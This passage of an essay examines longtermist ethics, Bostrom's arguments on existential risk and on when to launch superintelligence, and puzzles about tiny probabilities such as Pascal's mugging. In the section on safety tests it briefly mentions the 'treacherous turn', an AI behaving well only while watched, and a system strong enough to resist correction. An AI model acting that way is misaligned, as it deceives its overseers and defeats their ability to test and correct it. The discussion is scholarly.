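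*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) extends the complaint to investors, arguing that longtermist ethics "justify present-day sacrifices" for a greater tomorrow. One of its examples is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is a form of murder. But Andreessen was talking about people AI could save from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Those deaths are in the near future, so someone who gave no weight to distant generations could make the same argument.

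Torres, unlike O'Sullivan and Becker, thinks the danger of extinction is real. Replying to Balwit, Torres put the chance of human extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent, at least as high as the estimates Bostrom reported in 2013. Gebru and Torres also argue, in the abstract of their paper reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can properly test an undefined, all-purpose intelligence for safety. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence by a different route. But Torres rejects the longtermist account of why extinction would be so bad, and the idea that it would be a catastrophe of the same kind if humanity lived contentedly on Earth and never became anything else.

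The critics also disagree about the remedy. Singer doubts that ours is a uniquely important moment, and proposes returning to work on reducing poverty and improving education, which would do good whether or not the moment is special. Crary considers this far too mild, because Singer would keep the method she blames for the trouble. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, whereas 96 per cent do today, and asks what would happen to premature babies in a society that had given up trying to control nature.

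## Should people who may never exist count, and what follows if they do not?

Bostrom and Torres both think human extinction would be terrible, but for different reasons. Bostrom thinks nearly all of the loss lies in people who would never be born, and Torres rejects that view. Philosophers call the study of such questions population ethics. Every well-known answer has at least one consequence that almost nobody wants, so finding one in Bostrom's answer doesn't show that he is wrong.

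### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

Bostrom's 2003 argument relies on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter who has it. On this view, making people happier and creating more happy people are interchangeable ways to improve the world.

Derek Parfit worked out what this thought implies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a wonderful life scores 100 and a life no better than nothing scores zero, ten billion people at 100 add up to a trillion. A hundred trillion people at 0.02 add up to two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher, although each of their lives is barely worth living. Parfit later pictured such people with nothing but muzak and potatoes. On this view, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this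 the "repugnant conclusion".

It is tempting to say that we should just stop adding up. But Parfit also had an argument that reaches much the same place by small steps:

1. Start with ten billion people at 100.
2. Add ten billion others at 50, in some distant place where they affect nobody. Their lives are well worth living, so it is hard to see how adding them makes things worse.
3. Now put everyone at 80. The average was 75, so the total has gone up and the inequality has gone. That looks like an improvement.
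4. Twenty billion people at 80 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100. Go back to the first step and repeat.

After forty rounds there are about 10²² people, each with a score of just over 0.01. Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could hold ten times that many biological humans. Anyone who dislikes that world has to object to one of the steps, though none of them looks objectionable.

These problems count against the total view more than against Bostrom's argument. He compares a future full of good lives with no future at all, and someone can prefer the good lives without wanting a universe full of lives barely worth living. Suppose she avoids the repugnant conclusion by subtracting 20 from each life's score. Each future life at 100 then counts for 80, which weakens Bostrom's argument only slightly, because 10¹⁶ such lives still outweigh anything at stake today. Her view has its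 own problem, since it implies that adding people at 10, who are glad to be alive, makes the world worse.

Judging the world by average well-being weakens the case for prioritizing the long term more. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far. If 10¹⁶ more people lived twice as well, they would nearly double the average for all of history. Raising their number to 10⁵² would add almost nothing, so the size of the universe hardly matters. Extinction is still a great loss on this view, but only if future lives would be better than past ones. Few philosophers accept the average view, partly because it implies that in a world of people in agony, adding someone in slightly milder agony is an improvement.

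### People who would exist anyway

Many people's first reaction to Bostrom's 10²⁹ potential lives lost a second is that nobody exists to suffer the loss. This reaction fits the person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create a happy person wrongs no one. A couple who decide against having a child, for example, haven't done anything to the child. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the view in the 1970s by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

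If people who may never exist do not count, Bostrom's 2003 argument fails. Its large numbers include only people whose existence depends on what we do, and on this view it is no loss if they never exist. Correcting the estimates would not help, because each of those lives would still have zero weight.

Giving no weight to people who may never exist also has an implication that most people don't want. Parfit imagined a country choosing between conserving its resources and using them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse after that. But a policy on that scale also changes what jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The people born into the depleted country have lives worth living, and they would not have existed if the country had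 conserved. The policy has therefore made none of them worse off, and on a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with it. Parfit, who thought the policy was plainly wrong, called this the "non-identity problem".

Bostrom used the same fact in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*. He wrote that any action with a significant effect on the future leads different sperm to fertilise different eggs, so there are typically no future people, apart from fetuses and fertilised eggs, whom we can make better or worse off. A person-affecting view that covers "people who will exist" therefore amounts in practice to one that covers people who exist now.

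If people who may never exist do not count, critics of longtermism who also worry about the climate face an awkward problem. Torres thinks we should care equally about people whenever they live, but warming will change who is alive in 2200 as well as how they live. Parfit suggested a principle that would help. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Someone who accepts this can condemn depleting resources and wrecking the climate, yet still deny that extinction deprives unborn billions of anything, because extinction changes the number of people. This position is respectable, but it gives no guidance in the many real cases where a policy changes both who lives and how many.

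Most people with person-affecting sympathies also hold that it would be wrong to create a child whose life was nothing but pain. Combined with neutrality about happy lives, this view reverses the conclusion Bostrom draws from his numbers. Suppose one in a thousand of the 10¹⁶ people who could live on Earth had a life worse than nothing. Since the happy lives would count for nothing, the ten trillion miserable ones would weigh against letting humanity go on. Few of Bostrom's critics would welcome that result. They can avoid it by letting good lives outweigh bad ones, at least to some extent, but then they have to explain why good lives don't count for something on their own.

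### Discounting the future

Someone could instead accept that future people matter but hold that they matter less the later they live. Economists have good reasons to discount future money, for example that later people may be richer. Discounting well-being itself simply because of its date is much harder to defend. At 3 per cent a year, one death today counts for as much as 2.6 million deaths in five hundred years. Someone burying poison that would leak out in five centuries could therefore give very little weight to the many people it would kill.

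Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting, but Bostrom noted that they may not be able to avoid it altogether. If our actions could affect infinitely many people, the totals become infinite and nobody can say which is larger, unless later lives count for less.

A constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year reduces the value of a billion years of life on Earth to that of about a century, and settling space would not restore the total. People can't travel faster than light, so the number of stars within reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed. The discount shrinks the value of each life exponentially, which soon outweighs any growth in numbers. At 1 per cent a year, a life ten thousand years from now counts for about 10⁻⁴³ of a life today. Even the 10³⁸ simulated people whom Bostrom imagined living in the Virgo Supercluster would together count for less than one person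 today, and they could not fill the supercluster in ten thousand years.

Discounting also weakens Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed. Without it, he calculated, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, delaying the whole future by one year reduces its value by about 1 per cent, so a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about a year. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth about a decade. Bostrom's figure of ten million years holds only if the rate is no more than about a ten-millionth of 1 per cent. A rate that starts higher and then falls towards zero would weaken his case less than a constant one, and some economists favour falling rates for long-lived projects.

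Bostrom's 2003 argument can still hold for someone who dislikes the repugnant conclusion, or who discounts the future slightly at a rate that declines over time, but it fails under a strict person-affecting view or an ordinary constant discount rate. The last section of his paper is addressed to people who hold the person-affecting view.

### What Bostrom told them in 2003

Bostrom first supposed that nobody now alive would survive long enough to use the resources of space. Extinction would then cut an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be an enormous disaster, but he put it "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore treat existential risk as very important but not as the only thing that matters, and should choose what to work on by where she could do the most good.

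Bostrom then argued that the supposition was too confident. A Singularity might come within our natural lifetimes, or researchers might learn to reverse ageing. He said technological forecasts are so unreliable that nobody should be sure enough of a negative one to give these breakthroughs less than, say, a 1 per cent chance. People usually cite the same unreliability against such hopes. Anyone who lived to see these breakthroughs could gain billions of years of experience. A 1 per cent chance of a billion years is worth ten million years on average, or 250,000 times the 40 years they would otherwise expect.

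This assumes that the billionth year is worth as much to her as the fortieth. Bostrom admitted that extra money soon stops making people much happier, and observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he thought the benefits of extra health and mental power might not diminish in the same way.

If people who may never exist don't count, those who count only the living still have an overwhelming reason to avoid extinction, because it would end their own chance at the reward. They also have a reason for speed that total utilitarians lack, since they want the people alive now to reach the stars, and those people are ageing. Bostrom wrote that when speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe. He didn't say how that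 weighing would come out.

### A risk of 97 per cent

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighed only the interests of people now alive. He left out what he called "arcane" matters, such as digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. The paper is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compared the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or do nothing and die a little later. He thought this was a better comparison than the common one to Russian roulette.

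His simplest calculation needs two numbers. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and half of all people are over 30 or so, which leaves the average person about 40 years. With superintelligence, Bostrom supposed, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

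(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the share of people who die each year now (1/40) and m₁ the share who would die each year afterwards (1/1,400), and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching at once beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

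The 97 per cent limit depends on the 1,400 years and on people caring as much about their thousandth year as about the next one. Bostrom's later models let people discount their own future and dislike risking it, and his formulas then give very different limits.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% |
| Only 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% |
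| Only 60 more years, but twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 more years, later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same again, with moderate aversion to risk | 61% |

Bostrom calls 3 per cent a medium rate, and it more than halves the tolerable risk if life gets longer but no better. For risk aversion, he used a figure typical of health economics studies. Someone that averse to risk would refuse a coin toss between instant death and twice as many years, and would accept only if offered about two and a half times as many.

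All of these figures are break-even points between launching now and *never* launching. People can also wait, so no one should be content with a risk just below one of these points.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the machine safer, and meanwhile people go on dying. Bostrom assumed that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year and asked when the expected number of remaining years is highest. If r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

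(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The top of the fraction is roughly the loss from a year's delay, since about 2.5 per cent of people die in that year. The more another year of work would reduce the risk, the lower the risk should be before anyone launches. The table gives the delays this formula implies, assuming no discounting and no change in quality of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
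|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, a short delay is enough. If it hardly falls at all, waiting mainly raises people's chance of dying before the launch, so in the top row they should launch immediately even with a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Bostrom's own refinements reverse this surprising result. With a 3 per cent discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, the same people should wait about 29 years, but if life afterwards is twice as good, they should again launch immediately.

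The discount rate can therefore be a reason either to wait or to hurry. It makes distant centuries count for less, which is a reason not to take risks for them. But if life after superintelligence is much better, an impatient person also wants it sooner. The quality of that life has only a limited effect. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching while the risk is above 34 per cent, because a short wait would improve the chance of reaching it by enough to justify the delay.

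The length of the new life hardly matters, provided that it is long. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch superintelligence when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent for a life of 1,400 years, or 19.2 per cent for a life of a million. If superintelligence added only twenty years, they should wait until the risk fell to about 6 per cent.

These delays are tiny by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*, in which a percentage point of safety was worth a delay of more than ten million years. In this paper, if the risk is 20 per cent, a percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. Bostrom wrote both papers, and nearly all of the difference comes from whether people who don't yet exist count.

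Yudkowsky's position is compatible with the model, though. His research institute puts the risk above 90 per cent and sees no quick way to lower it. Those assumptions fall at the right-hand end of the table's top row, where the best delay is about three decades. If the risk were above 97 per cent and not falling at all, the best choice would be never to launch. On this view of ethics, Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how dangerous the machine is and how fast anyone can make it safer.

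### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work probably won't proceed at a steady pace. Researchers have to practise on weaker systems until the dangerous one exists. Once they can study it, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall": a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, several years at about the old pace, and then a long period with hardly any improvement. A month of waiting just after the system becomes available therefore adds much more safety than a month of waiting now. On most of the assumptions he tried, the best policy was to pause at that point for some months or a few years.

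It can even be worth speeding up the development of superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's cases, superintelligence would become possible in five years if nobody sped things up, but people do best by launching it after 1.3 years. He summarized his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Much depends on the windfall, which is an assumption of the model rather than a finding. MIRI expects something closer to the reverse, that the hardest problems will appear only once a system is strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it, which would make the final stage of development the dangerous one.

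Another version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests. Nobody knows whether the risk starts at 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between, but a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is then to let the results decide the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. The calculation leaves out Bostrom's own "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it is being watched. That possibility would make a run of passes much less reassuring.

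Bostrom was doubtful about government-imposed pauses. They might come too early and discredit later ones, exempt the armed forces, or drive the work to less scrupulous countries. Chips might keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive when it ended, or the pause might never end. He preferred that a leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, since that kind of pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He conceded that nobody could say who was ahead, and that any lead amounted to a few months.

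Others share the fear of a pause that never ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from 30 November, wolajacy (2026) used the same reversed slogan about everyone dying if no one builds it. wolajacy argues that rapid progress depends on heavy investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that lost momentum would be hard to regain, leaving only the slower improvement of computer chips. That may be right about investors. But slower progress could still produce the machine, and whether the delay would be worth it depends on how much safer the machine became in the meantime.

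### Who the average person is

The figure of 40 remaining years is an average, and almost everyone can expect more or fewer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with seventy years left should want to wait fourteen years. Bostrom acknowledged the conflict between their interests. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

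Bostrom argued that giving extra weight to helping those who are worse off, as many moral theories do, would bring the best launch date forward. This is a neat answer to critics who accuse him of forgetting the poor, but it assumes that the poor would get the treatment. His models give everyone the same 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. History gives little reason to expect such equal access, and if only a minority benefited, the argument for the rest of humanity to run the risk would fail.

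Bostrom also considered the idea that a human life is more or less complete at seventy. Anyone who believes this should want a much later launch, because the young would be risking their normal span for years of little value. Bostrom rejected the idea because he thought people undervalue great age by associating it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence would cure. He cited a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that those patients wanted to go on living, but not whether they would have risked their grandchildren's lives to do so.

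### Consent, children and other omissions

Olle Häggström, who has long counted Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complained that Bostrom said "not a word about consent", which a surgeon would get from the patient before operating. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he doesn't demand that everyone does, because that would amount to a ban.

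The surgery comparison fails here because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom could answer that people who die during a pause didn't consent to the pause either. But we don't usually think it's acceptable for a dying man to take a medicine that has an even chance of killing everyone on his street, however much he stands to gain and however few of his neighbours object in time.

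A variation on Bostrom's numbers illustrates the same point. In a footnote, he allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. Suppose a machine were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years of life each. With eight billion people, the survivors would live 336 billion years in total, against 320 billion for everyone if nobody built it. Building the machine would be a small improvement under the formula, though almost anyone would consider it the worst crime in history. Bostrom dropped future generations from the total view but kept its method of adding up years of life across people, regardless of who gains and who loses.

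Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He suggests that the average person would not accept a 95 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand, nor a 20 per cent chance, nor even 1 per cent. Other readers have pointed out that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and for a world they can understand.

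Bostrom discussed people who care about each other, and thought the effects on timing roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might accept an earlier one for hers. Häggström replied that this covers only people now alive. He cares about generations to come, and so do many others who have never heard of the total view. A person-affecting theory says that nobody is harmed if those generations never exist, but existing people could still care whether they do.

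Even a modest concern of this kind changes the result a good deal. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about their own lifespan should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of everyone who comes later, they can wait nearly twenty years, which cuts the remaining risk by about two-thirds, to 6 per cent.

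The model also leaves out fates worse than death. In the model, failure means that everyone dies at once, but it might instead mean that a few people use an obedient superintelligence to rule everybody else for ever. Bostrom noted that a misaligned machine might not kill everyone, and inferred that the tolerable risk of misalignment could be even higher than 97 per cent, but this follows only if the survivors are glad to have survived.

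Finally, superintelligence may not be the only way to save people who are now alive, because medicine might slow ageing without it. Bostrom worked out that if age-related decline were about to drop by 90 per cent, people could spend fifty years on safety and lose less than they would by waiting ten years without that drop. But he put no probability on this, so it doesn't affect his main results. The paper also doesn't mention cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In 2003 Bostrom had listed the revival of cryonics patients among the things a superintelligence would probably make possible. If it would, people frozen during a pause could still be revived after it. He has since agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer, but thinks that progress against ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

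### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting stance is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated truth, and that working out each part's implications separately is useful. His earlier papers did the same for the view that counts everyone who might ever live, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. The 2026 paper says its analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

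Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", meaning that Bostrom can publish a case for haste and, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring an assumption. Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to study first, especially if there may not be time for the rest. This is consistent with his 2016 book, where he was just as uneasy about politicians taking literally Bostrom's claim that a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk outweighs a million lives. The complaint about deniability has some force, because parts of the paper drop the condition. Its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, but the analogy is appropriate only if nobody but the patient has anything at stake.

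Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his earlier work, though he now asks a different question. He wrote in 2003 that people who count only the living should care about speed, and the 2026 paper cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count. At the end of *Superintelligence*, he called existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal standpoint.

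Bostrom's choice of question is some evidence about his priorities. His 2026 paper is entirely about people now alive, who were the subject of only one section at the end of his 2003 paper about the stars. Häggström saw hints of this shift in an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025. The shift may reflect a change in circumstances as much as a change in Bostrom. When superintelligence seemed likely to arrive after most of his readers were dead, its date made little difference to them, but now it could determine whether they die at all. He had also planned to work out the best timing for future generations, but he set that part aside because the paper was getting long, and he has said that he might never finish it.

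## Should a tiny chance of saving a vast future outweigh a certain good?

Bostrom claims that a minute reduction in existential risk might outweigh saving a billion lives. This claim depends on multiplying the number of future people by a very small probability, so someone who gives future people full moral weight can still reject it. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's work, Greaves and MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, consider objections to this kind of reasoning among the strongest against their view.

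### From expected value to fanaticism

To find the expected value of a choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A programme that is certain to save 1,000 people has an expected value of 1,000 lives. One with a 1 per cent chance of saving a million people has an expected value of 10,000 lives, though it will probably save nobody. Expected value theory is the view that the choice with the higher expected value is better, so on this view the second programme is better.

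Many people would accept that gamble, but the same reasoning applies however small the probability gets. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates this with a case named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. One charity would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and success would allow infinitely many blissful lives. Giving to the second charity has the higher expected value even if her donation has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of bringing this about, and even if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

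The problem arises even when the payoffs are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make that chance of it better than the certain benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept this. That includes many people who care only about the living, since one person's life could in principle keep getting longer.

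### Two muggers

Critics accuse Bostrom and Yudkowsky of such reasoning, and the two men also produced the best-known puzzle about it. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three and so on) 7.6 trillion levels high, and the mugger's number has one more arrow than that.

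The mugger is almost certainly lying, but the tiny chance that he isn't is enough to decide the calculation. Yudkowsky was attacking a standard way of assigning probabilities, in which a claim becomes half as likely for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. A claim that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about a million to one against. But adding one more arrow to the mugger's number takes hardly any information and makes the number unimaginably larger, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Some readers replied that the mugger might be just as likely to kill people *if* he gets the money. Yudkowsky later answered that the two chances would have to cancel exactly, because any difference between them, multiplied by such a number, would decide whether to pay.

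Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger, but admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about an AI that followed the calculation strictly. A person would laugh at the mugger, but such an AI might neglect the whole Earth for a tiny chance of affecting 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue and credited Yudkowsky with the name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for something better tomorrow. Pascal doubts that the mugger would deliver, and finds a bigger promise even less believable. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). His wallet is worth one happy day to him,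 so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, which makes the expected gain 100 days, less the one he gives up. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky thought these numbers were too small to cause real trouble. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, and at those odds the promise is worth less than the wallet. Bostrom's Pascal loses because he gives a single probability for every possible promise before he hears how large the promise is.

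Wilkinson reads the dialogue as an attempt to reduce fanaticism to absurdity. That makes it awkward that four years later Bostrom illustrated the value of reducing existential risk with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, ten thousand times smaller than the one at which Pascal hands over his wallet, though he acknowledged the problem in a note. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, exploits this weakness. Its mugger wants only a pint of beer, and he replaces the first mugger's claims of magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic odds that an everyday act might affect it. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, buying the pint has the expected value of saving one life if it improves humanity's chances by one part in 10⁵².

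### Disbelieving the mugger

Robin Hanson suggested a solution that keeps expected value reasoning but lowers the probability we should assign to the mugger's claim. The mugger claims that one person can decide the fate of a vast number of others. If *N* people exist, only a few of them can each control what happens to all the rest, so the chance of being one of those few is roughly 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, called this reduction in probability a "leverage penalty". The mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number, because the probability falls in proportion.

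The penalty has the strange consequence that people must sometimes reject very strong evidence, as Yudkowsky illustrated with another story. The mugger offers to save a googolplex of people (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When his victim refuses, the sky tears open and shows the mugger seated at a keyboard. She still doesn't believe him, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would require equally strong evidence, which is more than any human brain could take in. Later a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The victim has to reject those too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

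Yudkowsky noticed that she might pay anyway. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when the mugger is lying, seeing it raises the expected number of lives saved from about one to about a billion. But she would be paying while almost certain that it did no good, which he found "a bit suspicious". If he saw such a thing himself, he would decide that his original odds had been wrong, though he conceded that this was not logically coherent. He combined Hanson's penalty with the usual one for complexity because he knew of nothing better, and described the problem as still wide open.

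The penalty does much less damage to the case for protecting the far future. Yudkowsky supposed that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far decide whether that future happens. The odds against being one of those humans then start at about 10⁶⁸ to one. Ordinary evidence can overcome such odds. Any particular sequence of 226 coin tosses is equally improbable, and anyone can produce one in half an hour. Yudkowsky argued that looking around a room gives you experiences that almost nobody but an early inhabitant of Earth would have.

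That holds only if there really is room for so many future lives. Future civilisations might run many simulations of our time, in which case most people who seem to live now could not influence the galaxies. Yudkowsky considered 10²⁰ simulated copies for every original. That would shrink each person's expected influence by the same factor and reduce Bostrom's 10⁵² lives to 10³², which is still far more than enough for the argument to hold.

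### The devil's 50,000 trades

Hanson's penalty doesn't help when everyone knows the probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. You accept, and he offers another exchange, for ten times as many years at a probability 0.1 per cent lower than the last.

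| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but together they swap a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky prospects must be one of three kinds. On a "reckless" theory, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical, you should accept every trade. On a "timid" theory, you should refuse some trade, however many extra years the devil offers. The third kind rejects the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

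One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. If ten billion happy years are already nearly as good as a life can get, no promise of more can justify much extra risk. A ceiling might support maxipok, if any future without a catastrophe came close to that ceiling. But suppose a coin toss gives you either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery, and someone offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years if you accept one more second of misery when you lose. A low enough ceiling implies that you should refuse, which seems absurdly cautious. A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes the importance of helping people depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough wonderful lives had already been lived in distant galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly matter.

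Another way is to ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 will die on a given day, which most such men disregard. Someone who followed Buffon would accept 9,205 of the devil's trades and refuse the next one, however large the reward. The rule also depends on how finely we describe events. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity on 4 January 2055 is smaller than the chance that one does so this century, and we can push almost any risk under the threshold by dividing it into enough separate events.

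Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes. It avoids the problem of description but still makes a tiny difference in probability near the threshold matter more than any number of lives. Kosonen (2022) pointed out in her Oxford thesis that people who ignore small probabilities may also be open to "money pumps", series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off for certain.

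Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism. He argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence, citing studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing between two gambles today. In some cases they must prefer the safe option even though they know they would prefer the risky one whatever they learned about the past. Russell (2021) critically examined arguments of this kind in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against him in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

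Accepting fanaticism also creates problems, especially for Bostrom's argument. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite one. Even 10⁵² lives would then count for less than the smallest chance of eternal life, whether in Dyson's positronium or in heaven. The reasoning that lets Bostrom's figures outweigh a certain good would therefore also let infinite payoffs outweigh his figures. Being unsure about recklessness doesn't obviously help, because on a common way of handling moral uncertainty, giving it any credence at all makes a person reckless.

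Given this paradox, critics can't refute Bostrom's argument from tiny probabilities just by calling it fanatical, since every alternative has implications almost as strange. But his defenders can't treat multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value as routine either, and their case for reducing existential risk would be much stronger if it didn't need such probabilities.

### A likely disaster and a small contribution

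People who compare AI risk to Pascal's mugging often confuse the chance of catastrophe with the chance that a particular person's money or work will prevent it. Yudkowsky's institute puts the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, and many others put it at several per cent or more. The chance that one person's contribution will prevent it is nearly always tiny.

Yudkowsky has repeatedly denied that he argues from tiny probabilities. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote, "I don't multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts." He thought anyone who planned their life around a 1-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff would almost certainly fail. He also thought that if one project had only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate, there ought to be another with a better chance. He regretted coining "Pascal's mugging" because people had begun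 to use it for any appeal with high stakes.

Yudkowsky also distrusted small probabilities that people produce on demand. When the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky thought Fermi had no good reason for a figure as low as ten, and suspected that he would have said one per cent if he had foreseen the reply. That suspicion is fair, but advocates can invent convenient numbers just as easily.

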